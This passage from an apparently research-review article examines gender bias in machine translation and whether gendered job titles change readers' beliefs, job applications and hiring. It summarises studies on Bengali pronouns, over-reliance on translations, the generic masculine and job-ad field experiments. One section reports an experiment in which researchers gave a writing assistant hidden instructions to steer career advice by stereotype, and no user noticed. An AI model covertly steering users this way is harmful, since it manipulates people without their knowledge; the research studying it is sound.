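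Translating from English to Bengali produced two further problems. First, ChatGPT used the Bengali plural pronoun for the singular "they" in sentences such as "They are a doctor". It did this in all 50 sentences on all ten days, making the translations ungrammatical. The error is odd because every singular Bengali pronoun is gender-neutral. Second, ChatGPT showed men more respect than women. Bengali has an ordinary pronoun and a more respectful one, "tini", and an English sentence usually doesn't show which is appropriate. In the ten pairs of sentences that Ghosh and Caliskan tried, such as "He is an actor" and "She is an actor", ChatGPT used the respectful pronoun for the men and an ordinary one for the women. The nouns all had the right gender, so a test that checked only for misgendering would not have detected this difference.

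The pattern held in all ten pairs, but that is a small sample, and the test used an early version of ChatGPT. The test would be worth repeating with a current model, because the same choice arises in every language with polite forms.

Ghosh and Chatterjee (2024), in *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages*, explain why such errors matter to Bengali speakers. They write as native speakers who regularly use translation software, and they say they have no new data. One of their concerns is that a Bengali text can easily describe a non-binary person correctly, but the English translation then misgenders that person. They also imagine a novelist whose woman doctor becomes a man in English, so that the novelist has to convince foreign readers that she is a woman. They connect both problems to colonial history, which made English dominant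 and so made other languages fit its pronouns.

Ghosh and Chatterjee argue that low-resource languages suffer more from gender errors, but the evidence is mixed. Languages with gender-neutral pronouns lose something in English however much training text exists, and the Hungarian and Finnish results described earlier look much like the Turkish ones here. In the MiTTenS test, Robinson and colleagues found no clear pattern in which languages were hardest. GPT-4 did worst on Lingala and NLLB on Bengali, but Google's Gemini Pro did worst on Spanish.

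Scarce training data probably affects how well a system uses clues about gender more than it affects which pronoun the system chooses by default. One group of items in *Translate With Care* tests the use of clues in six languages with neutral pronouns and low to moderate amounts of training text. An Indonesian item says that Isabella likes sport, Ali likes music, and "he or she" wants to be a professional athlete, so the pronoun should refer to Isabella. GPT-4 chose the right pronoun for 89% of such items and Google Translate for 55%, which is little better than guessing between the two people. Four open models were right for between 22% and 40%. Models also left up to 32% of the text in these sentences untranslated, which may be a bigger problem for some users than a wrong pronoun.

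### Men in jobs associated with women

In Ghosh and Caliskan's Bengali test, ChatGPT translated male nurses, therapists and hairdressers as "she" on all ten days unless the text gave another clue to their gender. Without such a clue, the error rate for these men was 100%, the same as for women engineers. Fewer men than women were affected because ChatGPT treated fewer jobs as female. Thai had the most jobs treated as female, at 13 of the 50.

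Men can be misgendered even when the source makes their gender clear, as the Italian translation of a male housekeeper as "la governante" showed. Robinson and colleagues included a similar case in their test set, a Spanish passage about a man called Mario who works as a housekeeper. They also illustrate an error unrelated to job stereotypes, in which a German text refers to Professor Tacettin Güntekin as "er" (he) but the English translation reads "She was known for her books". The system may have failed to recognise Tacettin as a man's name and given too little weight to the pronoun, though a single example can't confirm this.

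There is good evidence that systems misgender men in jobs stereotyped as female, but hardly any about how this affects them. Savoldi and colleagues timed corrections into the masculine without separating jobs by stereotype, and the average man in their experiment had much less to correct than the average woman. A male nurse translating his CV from Bengali would have more to correct than that average man, and might spend as long on it as a woman engineer. An experiment that assigned texts by job as well as gender could easily check this.

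### Users who can't read one of the languages

The editing experiment involved people who knew both languages, but most users don't. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, cite an estimate that 99.97% of machine translation users are not professional translators. Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues (2025), in *Translation in the Hands of Many*, point out that many users have little or no knowledge of at least one of the languages.

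Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, studied how such people respond to errors. They recruited visitors at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., and kept 452 valid responses. Participants helped a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost in the museum. They read four Spanish messages about where she had been, each with an English translation. For each message, they judged the translation, chose which of two pictures matched the Spanish, and said how confident they were. They then found out whether their choice was right.

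The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two contained one of three kinds of error, depending on the participant. The first kind made the English visibly odd, such as "a bristle instrument" for a stringed instrument. The second changed the meaning but still pointed to the right picture. The third changed the meaning and pointed to the wrong picture. For example, "Vi una historia cobrar vida" ("I saw a story come to life") was translated as "I saw history come to life", and one of the pictures showed a historical speech.

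Participants with high Spanish proficiency noticed all three kinds of error, while those with some Spanish noticed only the odd English. Those with no Spanish didn't reliably notice any of the errors, although other English speakers had spotted the odd English when Xiao and colleagues checked their materials. People with little or no Spanish also chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading, but their confidence didn't fall significantly.

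Xiao and colleagues call this over-reliance, but they don't think these users simply believed the translations. Participants without good Spanish seemed to rely on the translations because they couldn't judge them and had nothing else to use. Participants who got the misleading translations were more likely to report comparing the English with the Spanish, but doing so helped only those who knew Spanish well.

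Odd English made participants less willing to use the translator again, and so did misleading errors, which could lead them to answer incorrectly. The effect was small. On a five-point scale, average willingness was 2.81 after odd English, 2.90 after misleading errors and 3.00 after errors that changed the meaning harmlessly. The museum setting made it unusually easy to learn from a mistake, because participants found out the right answer within seconds.

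Xiao and colleagues tested translation errors in general, and none of their 16 messages gives a person the wrong gender. The closest is "Había varias pantallas chicas" (there were several small screens), which became "There were several girls in glasses". Applying their results to misgendering is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one. If the doctor is a woman, "He is a good doctor" is wrong but perfect English, so it resembles the errors that only people with good Spanish noticed. A reader who never meets the doctor also won't get the feedback that made museum visitors reconsider.

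Some gender errors are easier to spot than this. In one of Robinson and colleagues' examples, a Bengali sentence about an aunt becomes "Sarah is my aunt. I really like his jokes." A careful reader of English could see that something is wrong, although the museum results suggest that some people would miss it. A photograph or a familiar name can also reveal the mistake.

Many people who translate into a language they can't read check the output by translating it back. An experiment that Carpuat and colleagues cite found that this made users more confident without improving the translation. The check can also miss gender errors. Suppose a woman writes "I am your new doctor" and the Spanish comes out as "Soy su nuevo médico", in the masculine. Translating it back gives her original sentence, because English doesn't mark the gender of "doctor". The check hides the mistake and gives her more reason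 to trust the translation.

This affects public services too. Carpuat and colleagues describe a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the United Kingdom, 33% of whom had used machine translation at work. Most of this use was in health and social care, with some in legal, emergency and police services. Formal training was uncommon, and many respondents used their own devices and free tools such as Google Translate and ChatGPT.

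### Asylum, health care and the courts

A wrong gender could plausibly do the most damage in these settings, but the evidence of such damage is weakest here. Dev and colleagues' respondents suggested that if a translated message used masculine words, a doctor might not ask a non-binary patient about pregnancy before prescribing a new medicine. They also suggested that mistranslated evidence could lead to a refused visa or a wrongful conviction. They had been asked what might happen, and none of them described an actual case.

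Journalists have reported asylum claims that machine translation damaged, but the errors weren't about gender. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes a Pashto-speaking refugee who told American interviewers that she had been alone during one event. Her written application seemed to mention other people because the software had changed "I" to "we", and the court rejected her claim. The Star's *AI’s ‘insane’ translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023) describes a Brazilian asylum seeker's application that had wrong place names and reversed sentences. The Afghan case makes it plausible that a wrong "he" or "she" could also lead a court to reject a claim, by making an applicant's accounts of a partner or a child seem to conflict.

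The lack of a well-known gender case is weak evidence that there have been none, because such a case would be unlikely to come to light. The Afghan error was found only after a translator who knew the language went through the documents, looking for the source of a discrepancy that the court had treated as important. Most decisions don't get that kind of review. If a translated letter calls a woman "he" and an official then meets her, the official will probably correct the pronoun without recording why it was wrong.

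*Women's challenges and gender inequality implications*, a conceptual article about the British asylum system, criticises the Home Office for using questionnaires, machine translation and informal language help in place of interpreted interviews for some nationalities. It discusses a range of difficulties women face and doesn't measure translation errors. But an applicant who never speaks to an interpreter has one fewer opportunity to discover that her form uses the wrong pronoun for her or for the man who threatened her.

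Comparing the two texts may not reveal the problem either. If a Bengali statement uses a gender-neutral pronoun and the English translation uses "he", a reviewer who checks every word will find the translation legitimate unless they know from another source that the person was a woman. Carpuat and colleagues add that translation can be hidden inside another program or website, so a reader may not realise that a machine chose the pronoun. A caseworker who doesn't know this will naturally blame the applicant for the inconsistency, and the translation error will make the applicant look unreliable in the file.

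## Do gendered job titles change what readers believe?

Masculine job titles make readers think of fewer women, at least while they are reading. In one French experiment, the difference was about ten percentage points. It is much less certain that a mistranslated title changes what anyone believes about a job, because no published experiment seems to have shown people machine-translated text and then measured their beliefs. Savoldi and colleagues measured editing effort instead. Any effect on beliefs therefore has to be inferred from research on human-written language, image search and AI writing assistants.

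A masculine job title can change what readers believe about a job only if they first take the title to mean a man and then draw a conclusion about the job in general. Few readers would take "he" in an English translation such as "he is a doctor" to mean a woman, so only the second step is in doubt. With a masculine noun in French, Spanish or German, both steps are uncertain, and most of the research is about the first.

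### The dispute over the generic masculine

In French, "les caissiers" (cashiers, masculine) can include women, but "les caissières" can only be women. Critics of the generic masculine argue that this asymmetry makes women less visible in the text and therefore in readers' minds. They want writers to use alternatives, most often the pair form "les caissiers et caissières". French also has a contracted form with a dot in the middle of the word, and German has contracted forms with a capital I ("PolitikerInnen", politicians) or a star.

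Defenders of the generic masculine reply that it is neutral, so the longer forms are unnecessary. Many also dislike the alternatives. Xiao, Strickland and Peperkamp report in *How Fair is Gender-Fair Language?* that the Académie Française warned that the dotted form could put French "in mortal danger". The education minister later ordered schools not to teach it. *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Bavaria and Lower Austria have restricted similar German forms in public institutions.

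Experiments can test the claim about meaning, which bears on what readers believe, unlike the complaint about ugly or unreadable spellings. Defenders are right that the wider evidence on grammatical gender and thought is mixed. In a short overview, *Does language and consequently LLMs amplify gender stereotypes?*, Wössner (2026) attributes this to studies that include nouns for objects, and notes that most studies of nouns for people find a clear effect. Job titles are nouns for people, so the mixed results give defenders little support.

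As Wössner mentions, speakers of genderless languages such as Turkish and Finnish also show a male bias, so masculine grammar can't be the only cause of that bias.

### What readers picture when they see a masculine plural

In *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted*, Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues (2008) gave people pairs of sentences in French, German or English. The first sentence named a group, such as spies, using the masculine plural in French and German. The second mentioned men or women in the group, and participants decided whether it sensibly continued the first.

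In French and German, readers accepted men more often than women in groups named with a masculine noun, whether the job was stereotypically male (spies), female (beauticians) or neutral (singers). If they had understood the masculine generically, they should have accepted women among the beauticians at least as readily as men. In English, where these nouns have no gender, the answers followed the stereotype. The masculine form therefore seems to have outweighed the stereotype in French and German. In a 2012 follow-up, Gygax and others explicitly reminded participants that masculine nouns can include women, which reduced the bias but did not remove it.

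Xiao, Strickland and Peperkamp asked for percentages, because a choice between "sensible" and "not sensible" doesn't show how many women readers imagine. Their French participants each read a few lines about a professional gathering in Amiens or Frankfurt, with the job title in the masculine, the pair form or the dotted form, and then used a slider to estimate the shares of men and women who attended. The first study had 153 participants and used neutral jobs, such as musician. The second had 305 and used stereotyped jobs, such as electrician and cashier.

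The researchers compared the answers with an earlier survey in which French speakers in Switzerland estimated the share of women in each job after seeing both the masculine and the feminine title. The last three columns below combine the survey averages with the researchers' published differences.

| Type of job | Share of women in the earlier survey | After the masculine | After the pair form | After the dotted form |
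|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 49% | 38% | 48% | 48% |
| Stereotypically male | 19% | 26% | 38% | 38% |
| Stereotypically female | 78% | 58% | 60% | 66% |

For neutral jobs, the masculine form lowered readers' estimate of the share of women by about ten points, and either alternative brought it back to the survey figure. For electricians and other stereotypically male jobs, the alternatives raised the estimate to twice the survey figure. For stereotypically female jobs, the estimate stayed below the survey figure with every form. The survey recorded what people believe about these jobs, which may differ from actual employment.

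In the same study, the stereotype also mattered more than the wording. Across all three forms, estimates averaged 61% women for the female jobs and 35% for the male ones, a gap of 26 points. Switching from the masculine to an alternative raised the estimates by only seven to nine points. Readers of a masculine plural like "les caissiers" still thought most of the cashiers were women. This is somewhat reassuring for translations that use masculine plurals for mostly female jobs, but it doesn't apply to a masculine singular for one particular person.

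It is not clear whether wording matters more for some jobs than others. The second study's main analysis found no such difference. But when Xiao, Strickland and Peperkamp added data from a pilot study, bringing the total to 447 participants, the pair form raised estimates by about 18 points for male jobs and by less than 5 for female ones.

### Naming celebrities in twelve laboratories

Brohmer and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 2,697 participants from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They repeated and extended a German experiment from 2001 that had 90 participants. Participants thought they were answering a survey about media use and had to name three people in each of six categories: singers, athletes, politicians, television hosts, writers and actors. The researchers varied the form of the nouns and counted how many women participants named.

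| Form of the prompt | Women named, compared with the masculine |
|---|---|
| Neutral ("three persons in the domain of politics") | 19% more |
| Pair form | about 40% more |
| Star | about 55% more |
| Capital I | about twice as many |

The direct replication used only the four categories from 2001, which allowed 12 names per person. Participants named about 2.5 women after the masculine, 3.6 after the pair form and 5.5 after the capital I. Taken together, the two alternatives led participants to name more women than the masculine did, by 0.84 standard deviations, compared with 0.59 in the 2001 experiment. An effect of 0.84 is large by psychology's usual conventions. The effect did not clearly depend on participants' politics or on whether they liked gender-fair language, though a larger sample might have revealed some difference.

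The neutral prompt is the most informative for translation. It mentions no gender, yet it produced only slightly more women than the masculine prompt did. Some participants had taken the masculine to mean only men, or the capital I to mean only women. When Brohmer and colleagues left out the 127 people whose answers followed these readings, the difference between the neutral and masculine prompts was no longer statistically significant. So most of the gap in the table exists because the alternatives bring women to mind. The masculine seems to add little to people's existing tendency to think of men.

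This result also bears on Zifonun's objection to experiments with definite phrases like "the spies", because "Name three politicians" is indefinite. The masculine form produced results close to those of the neutral wording, as defenders of the generic masculine would hope. But they would also expect the pair form to make no difference, and it changed the answers.

Naming celebrities tests memory, and someone who lists three male athletes may know that many athletes are women. The participants also thought men were more visible than women in every category except singing. The result might differ for nurses or hairdressers.

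### Job titles and children

The wording of job titles might affect children more than adults, because children know less about most jobs. *Warm-hearted businessmen, competitive housewives?* (Vervecken, Gygax and colleagues, 2015) summarises earlier studies that asked German- and Dutch-speaking primary-school children who can succeed in traditionally male jobs. Children who heard a masculine title mostly chose men, while those who heard both the masculine and feminine titles rated men's and women's chances as more equal. Brohmer and colleagues note that girls also reported less interest in the jobs when the title was masculine.

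In the 2015 study, Vervecken and colleagues read 15 job titles aloud to 222 French-speaking Swiss pupils aged 12 to 17, with a short description of each job. About half heard the masculine form and the rest heard the pair form. The pupils rated who could succeed in each job on a scale from 1 (only men) to 5 (only women), where 3 meant men and women equally.

For male-dominated jobs, the average rating was 2.11 after the masculine form and 2.38 after the pair form, closing about 30% of the distance to equality. For female-dominated jobs, the average moved from 3.63 to 3.48, about a quarter of the distance. The pair form also narrowed the difference in how warm pupils thought workers in male- and female-dominated jobs would be, but had no effect on how competent they thought the workers were.

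More recent evidence is less favourable to the pair form. *Can gender-fair language modify vocational representations?*, published by Sato, Pittet and colleagues in August 2026, reports two experiments with French-speaking adolescents in the same age range. The pupils read detailed descriptions of stereotyped jobs and rated the workers' warmth and competence, as well as whether they felt they would belong. The pair form did not make their perceptions more inclusive. Stereotypes about the job mattered more, especially for girls.

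Gygax and Gabriel co-authored both papers, so this failure to find an effect was reported by researchers who had earlier found one, and it should count for a lot. It doesn't overturn the result about success, because Sato and colleagues measured other things. The title may have made so little difference because a detailed description tells a reader much more about a job than its title does. A machine-translated careers website would look more like the 2026 materials than like a title read aloud with a brief explanation.

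### From biased search results to a hiring choice

The experiments on nouns mostly test what a word brings to mind. They don't show whether people who keep seeing men in a job come to believe it is a man's job. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) tested this with image search, and is the closest test of whether an algorithm's biased output changes beliefs about occupations.

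To check whether search results reflect the local society, research assistants first searched Google Images for "person" in the main local language of 37 countries, and then 52, and recorded the share of men in the first 100 pictures. Countries with more gender inequality had more men in the results, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.50. The share of men was about 90% in Hungary and Turkey and about 50% in Iceland and Finland.

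Vlasceanu and Amodio then showed 130 Americans mock pages of image results for four obscure jobs: chandler, draper, peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). The pages used real pictures and showed either 90% men or an even split of men and women. Every participant saw all four jobs, each in a randomly chosen version. Before and after seeing the pages, participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job. They then said who was more likely to be hired, and finally chose between a male and a female applicant from their photographs.

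The paper gives the averages in the second row below, and the others follow approximately from its test statistics.

| Share of answers favouring a woman | Pages with 90% men | Pages with 50% men |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to do the job, before seeing the page | 36% | 39% |
| More likely to do the job, after seeing the page | 31% | 58% |
| More likely to be hired | 27% | 56% |
| Chosen by the participant for the job | 39% | 64% |

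Participants chose the woman about 25 percentage points more often after seeing a gender-balanced page than after seeing a mostly male one. In a statistical analysis, the change in their beliefs about who typically does the job accounted for roughly two-thirds of this difference.

Most of the change in participants' beliefs came from the balanced pages. Participants already assumed that these workers were men, and the male-dominated pages didn't change that assumption by a statistically significant amount. Similarly, in the celebrity experiment, the masculine prompt produced results close to those of the neutral one. If biased translation works the same way, its main effect may be to remove examples that would have corrected readers' assumptions. For example, a reader who expects engineers to be men won't be surprised by a news story about a woman engineer if the translation calls her "he".

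That conclusion is tentative, because a further study with 137 people found that pages showing 90% men did make participants' idea of the typical worker more male. Pages showing 70% women moved it about three times as far in the other direction. In a final study with 128 people, participants chose the woman about 33 points more often after seeing pages of mostly women than after seeing pages of mostly men.

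The hiring choice was hypothetical, and participants judged each applicant only from a photograph. They also answered the same question immediately before and after seeing the page, so some may have guessed what the researchers were testing. Even so, the experiments show that seeing a skewed set of examples once can change people's decisions as well as their opinions.

### A writing assistant with a deliberate bias

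Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, tested text instead of images. They asked 123 undergraduates to write a career plan for a fictional student. The male and female versions of the student's biography differed only in name and pronouns. Some participants worked without AI, some used a language model with neutral instructions, and the rest used the same model with hidden instructions to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones.

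With the biased assistant, 71% of participants recommended a job that matched the stereotype, compared with 39% with the neutral assistant and 45% without AI. The change was mostly in the plans for women. With the biased assistant, participants recommended a typically female job to 70% of the women, compared with 15% with the neutral one. None of the 42 people who used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual in its suggestions.

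These results show that stereotypes in a system's output can pass into what people write, but they don't show that anyone's beliefs changed. Students may have accepted suggestions just to finish the task. Hossain and colleagues also used instructions that made their assistant far more stereotyped than the same model was with neutral ones. A translation system has no such instructions, and it adds only the person's gender, since the source text already gives the job.

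### What carries over to translation

Familiarity is probably the biggest difference between these experiments and ordinary reading. People who know nothing about wigmakers have good reason to treat a page of pictures as evidence about who makes wigs. But they have met dozens of doctors and seen hundreds more on television, so one translated "he" should barely change their view of who becomes a doctor. The available comparison fits this, though it is rough because the two studies asked different questions. *Representativeness and face-ism*, a paper on image search, cites an experiment by Kay in which search results changed people's estimates of the gender split in occupations by about 7%. After people saw Vlasceanu and Amodio's pages about obscure jobs, their answers differed by 27 points. If familiarity explains the gap, translations would matter most for jobs that readers seldom encounter,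 and for children.

Pictures may also affect people more than text does. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online images amplify gender bias* that people process images more quickly and remember them better. A page of image results also shows many workers at once, next to the name of the job. A pronoun in a translated email is easy to overlook, particularly if the email is about something else. A single translation therefore probably has a much smaller effect than Vlasceanu and Amodio found.

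However, people see far more than one translation. Vlasceanu and Amodio suggest that repeated exposure could have a cumulative effect, but each of their participants saw only one page per job. The German experiment gives some reason to doubt a cumulative effect, because its participants had been reading masculine plurals all their lives, yet a small change in the wording of one question was enough to make them name many more women. Wording seems to affect what people think of at that moment, and this can change quickly in either direction. The experiment didn't measure long-term beliefs, so it doesn't show that they stay the same.

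There is a little evidence that the effect can last for hours. In two older experiments that Xiao, Strickland and Peperkamp describe, one German and one French, participants read about a gathering and, a few hours later, estimated the share of women there. The pair form still produced higher estimates than the masculine, although in the German experiment only for stereotypically male jobs. But these participants were remembering a particular group of people. They could have remembered a meeting of mostly male scientists without changing their beliefs about scientists in general.

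Readers who know a text is machine-translated might discount its pronouns, especially if they know the original was in a genderless language. No experiment seems to have tested this. The closest evidence is from the 2012 study, where the reminder about masculine nouns only partly worked even though participants had the correct explanation in front of them. Readers of translated web pages usually get no such reminder.

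A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give people several machine-translated articles about an unfamiliar job, correct the genders by hand in half the readers' copies, and ask everyone a week later who does that job. Telling some readers that a machine had translated the articles would show whether a warning helps.

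## Do gendered job titles change who applies and who is hired?

Gendered job titles sometimes change who applies, but apparently not on average. In two large field experiments, researchers replaced masculine wording in job advertisements with forms that include women. Neither experiment found more women applying overall, though both found an increase for some advertisements. The evidence on hiring comes mostly from simulations, in which a masculine title lowered women's chances in one language and raised them in another.

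Papers on translation often claim more than this. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues write that biased translations shape how people see gender roles, which "influences hiring practices, career aspirations, and wage disparities". Their experiment measured which gender translation systems used, not effects on jobs or pay. For the claim about hiring, they cite a policy plan, the European Union's Gender Equality Strategy for 2020–2025. Its objectives include challenging stereotypes and closing gender gaps in the labour market, according to the European Commission's *Achievements in gender equality*. The EU evidently thinks stereotypes matter for work, but experiments are needed to test whether a job title changes who gets the job.

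### Gender-neutral advertisements on a Latin American job site

Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023), in *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, worked with Get on Board, a technology job site. Between April and November 2020, the site's staff edited a random half of all new ads before publishing them. They reworded sentences to avoid masculine nouns where they could, and otherwise wrote both forms, changing "ingeniero" (engineer) to "ingeniera/o". Applicants didn't know about the experiment and would naturally have assumed that employers had chosen the wording.

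The main analysis covers 2,201 ads, which received 104,680 applications. The editing changed women's share of applicants by −0.1 percentage points, and the margin of error rules out an increase of more than about 1.3 points.

The result was different for edited ads that appeared among mostly unedited ones. For each ad, Del Carpio and Fujiwara calculated the proportion of staff-edited ads among those with similar titles from the same week, which applicants would probably have seen in the same list. In the quarter of ads where this proportion was lowest (about 20% on average), editing raised women's share by 3.7 points, compared with an average of 14.6% for unedited ads. For the other three-quarters, the estimates were slightly negative and not statistically significant.

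Their explanation is that applicants treat the wording as information about the employer. If one company writes "ingeniera/o" and the rest write "ingeniero", a woman may conclude that this company is unusually keen to employ women, but she can't draw that conclusion if most companies write "ingeniera/o". In a second experiment, which supports this explanation, Del Carpio and Fujiwara showed two fictional ads, one masculine and one neutral, to 546 women who had trained for technology jobs with the non-profit organisation Laboratoria. The women said they were more likely to apply for the neutral one, and expected that company to employ more women and offer a better work-life balance. The differences were larger for whichever ad they saw second, when they could compare it with the first. The wording did not affect whether they thought they met the job's requirements.

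The experiment also has some evidence on a more important question for translation, whether a masculine ad drives women away when the ads around it are neutral. Unedited ads with many edited neighbours didn't get a significantly smaller share of women than other unedited ads, and the estimates were, if anything, slightly positive. So a masculine ad seems to miss out on extra women applicants rather than lose the ones it would have had. The test is rough because 43.5% of the unedited ads already had no masculine or feminine words in the title or job description.

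Results for subgroups often don't hold up. The abstract of the first version of *Do Gender-Neutral Job Ads Promote Diversity?* highlighted an increase for non-remote jobs in certain fields, but the version revised in February 2026 reports no clear difference between remote and non-remote jobs. The finding about neighbouring ads has better support. The number of neighbouring ads that staff edited was random, and the pattern disappeared when Del Carpio and Fujiwara substituted ads that employers posted one or two months later, which applicants couldn't have seen.

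### Three extra characters in a German job title

A translation system may get only the title wrong, and a German experiment changed nothing else. Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026), in *The Gender of Opportunity*, worked with the job platform Workwise on 1,898 ads. For a random half, the platform changed the title from the masculine, such as "Entwickler" (developer), to a form that includes women, such as "Entwickler:in". Across all the ads, this had no significant effect on the number of applications from women. The results for the three types of job were:

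| Type of job | Women's share of employment | Change in women's applications per ad |
|---|---|---|
| IT and development | 16.3% | −0.1 |
| Business and management | 43.9% | +2.4 |
| Marketing and sales | 54.0% | −0.9 |

Only the increase for business and management was statistically significant. Gorny and colleagues describe it as nearly 50%, relative to the average of 4.9 applications from women for masculine titles in that category. The true increase was probably closer to a third. Their statistical model estimates the change as if an ad could receive fewer than zero applications, which exaggerates the effect when many ads receive none. About 30% of these ads received no applications from women.

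The result could also be luck, since it only just passes the usual test of significance and is one of three job categories tested. Gorny and colleagues had planned to analyse the categories separately but hadn't predicted which would show an effect. They suggest that women already expect IT workplaces to be male and marketing ones to be mixed, so business jobs are where a title can change their minds. Two further results fit this account. Women clicked on the business ads about 40% more often when the title included them. Such titles also seemed to attract more women to IT jobs at companies outside the IT industry, though that increase fell just short of significance.

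Gorny and colleagues surveyed 178 people with hiring experience, who on average expected the inclusive titles to put men off, but men's applications did not fall in any category.

Hetjens and Hartmann (2024), in *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings*, analysed data from ordinary use of the recruitment platform StepStone and found that women made up a larger share of the people viewing ads with certain gender-sensitive titles. The correlation was strongest for titles containing the feminine ending "-in". But people who view an ad may not apply, and employers who write such titles may attract women for other reasons.

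### Stereotyped words and pronouns in English

Much of the advice to employers is about English ads, where the concern is words like "determined" rather than the gender of nouns. Hetjens and Hartmann describe laboratory experiments by Gaucher and others in which women were less interested in a job when its ad used many stereotypically masculine words.

On real job sites the effect almost disappears. In *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, Castilla and Rho (2023) scored American ads by how stereotypically feminine their wording was. They had data on 296,000 ads and 487,000 job seekers, according to MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women*. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with a 0.3% increase in the probability that a woman, rather than a man, would enquire about the job. They then offered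 about 1,500 people a part-time research job with a randomly assigned masculine, feminine or neutral description, and found no significant effect on whether women applied.

These results are a good reason to distrust laboratory findings about job ads, but they have little bearing on translation. A biased translation system usually errs by referring to a person of unknown gender as "he", rather than by changing "supportive" to "assertive".

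Horvath and Sczesny (2015), in *Reducing Women's Lack of Fit with Leadership?*, describe two older laboratory studies. In one, women felt more ignored and less motivated to pursue a job when the description used "he" and "his" instead of "he/she" and "his/her". In the other, women were more interested in typically male jobs when the ad used titles like "linewoman" than when it used "lineman" or a neutral title.

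An English ad translated from Hungarian might say "he will lead a team of five", and a reader could take this as a request for a man. Explicit requests for men seem to affect who applies and who is hired. Del Carpio and Fujiwara cite a study of a Chinese job board that banned explicit gender requests, after which women's share of applicants for the affected jobs rose by about five percentage points from 5.6%. They also cite an Austrian study in which ending such requests raised the probability of hiring a woman by five percentage points from 3%. A stray "he" is a weaker sign that the employer wants a man than an explicit request, but probably a stronger one than "ingeniero", which Spanish speakers are used to seeing as the conventional form. Translation into English could therefore have larger effects than the Spanish and German experiments suggest.

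### How employers judge the applicants

A job title can also affect whoever reads the applications. Horvath and Sczesny asked 363 business and economics students in Austria to imagine hiring either a project leader or a chief executive. Each student read a German ad and one CV, from either a woman or a man with the same qualifications, and rated the applicant's suitability. The ad gave the job title in the masculine ("Geschäftsführer"), in the masculine followed by "(m/w)" for "male/female", or as a feminine and masculine pair.

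Students rated the woman as less suitable than the man for the chief executive's job when the title was masculine. The gap was smaller with "(m/w)" and disappeared with the pair. The wording made no difference for the project leader's job, or to how competent the students thought either applicant was. This is fairly weak evidence. A direct test of whether the gap for the chief executive's job depended on the wording fell short of significance. After Horvath and Sczesny removed 44 students who had forgotten the applicant's gender, the study had only a 62% chance of detecting the effect they were looking for. The students were also not recruiters, and each saw only one applicant.

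Giving women feminine job titles instead of masculine ones can backfire, as it did in studies of Polish. *Side effects of gender-fair language* (Cisłak, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2013) reports three studies in which participants rated a woman applying for a job less favourably when her title was feminine than when it was masculine. The first two studies used an invented occupation, "diarolog" in the masculine and "diarolożka" in the feminine, so that participants couldn't have an opinion about the job itself. The third used real occupations and found the same penalty in stereotypically male and female jobs. Conservatives penalised the feminine title more than liberals did. *Backlash Over Gender-Fair Language* (Budziszewska, Hansen and Bilewicz) also used invented titles and found that men were less willing to employ women with feminine titles, but women were not.

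In German the effect was the opposite. Formanowicz, Hodel and Sczesny, in *Why Using Feminine Job Titles in German is Profitable for Women*, analysed answers from 331 native speakers recruited through a Swiss university. Participants read a letter from a woman applying to work as, for example, a carpenter or physicist. They rated her chances of being hired at 5.20 on a seven-point scale when she used the feminine title and 4.92 when she used the masculine. The difference is small, and part of it came from how participants judged her German, which they rated at 6.05 with the feminine title and 5.45 with the masculine.

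A translation error could plausibly lose someone a job in this way. An employer who reads "Physiker" in a woman's letter will probably blame her for the mistake, since nothing else in a fluent translation suggests that a machine made it. Some employers may not realise that she is a woman. Formanowicz and colleagues excluded 66 participants who remembered the applicant as a man, and suspect that they did so because of the masculine title.

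They attribute the difference between the two languages to custom, because feminine titles are ordinary in German but were still unusual in Polish. If they are right, a system that wrongly gave a Polish woman a masculine title in 2013 may have slightly improved her chances. That translation did her no harm on the measured-loss view, but it still wronged her on the intrinsic view. Their explanation also implies that the harm from a masculine default should grow in any language where feminine titles are becoming normal.

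### How a translated title could reach employers and applicants

The people in these experiments read text that humans had written or edited. Applying the results to translation also requires knowing where machine-translated job titles appear and how many people read them. Four kinds of text seem most likely to matter.

Machine translation can affect hiring most directly when an employer translates a job ad to recruit people who speak another language. If the translation uses only a masculine title, it could reduce the number of applicants and also break the law in some countries, such as Austria, which prohibits such ads. The Austrian rule doesn't seem to have been very effective. Horvath and Sczesny cite an Austrian study from 2009 that found 27 masculine titles for every gender-fair one in ads for leadership jobs. Where people already write ads this way, a translation system that defaults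 to masculine titles makes little difference.

CVs and professional biographies are the second route, for which the German experiment with application letters is the best guide. A woman who reads the target language can take the time to correct a mistranslated title, but otherwise she may send it without knowing what it says.

A job portal can show one wrong title in several places. Workwise, for example, reposts its ads on partner sites, which bring in about 60% of its traffic. Portals also have to match titles across languages. On Get on Board, a search for "web developer" also finds ads for a "desarrollador web". If a portal translated every title automatically, however, all its employers would appear to use the same masculine forms, and applicants would have no reason to think worse of any one of them. By Del Carpio and Fujiwara's reasoning, this would reduce the effect on applications,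 even though many more women would see a masculine title.

Job portals and employers may take their titles from an occupation database. BERUFENET, the German federal employment agency's database, lists every title in both the feminine and the masculine, so software that uses it doesn't have to infer either form. If a publisher machine-translated its database and kept only one form of each title, every website that relied on the database would get only that form.

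### An example with 100 applicants

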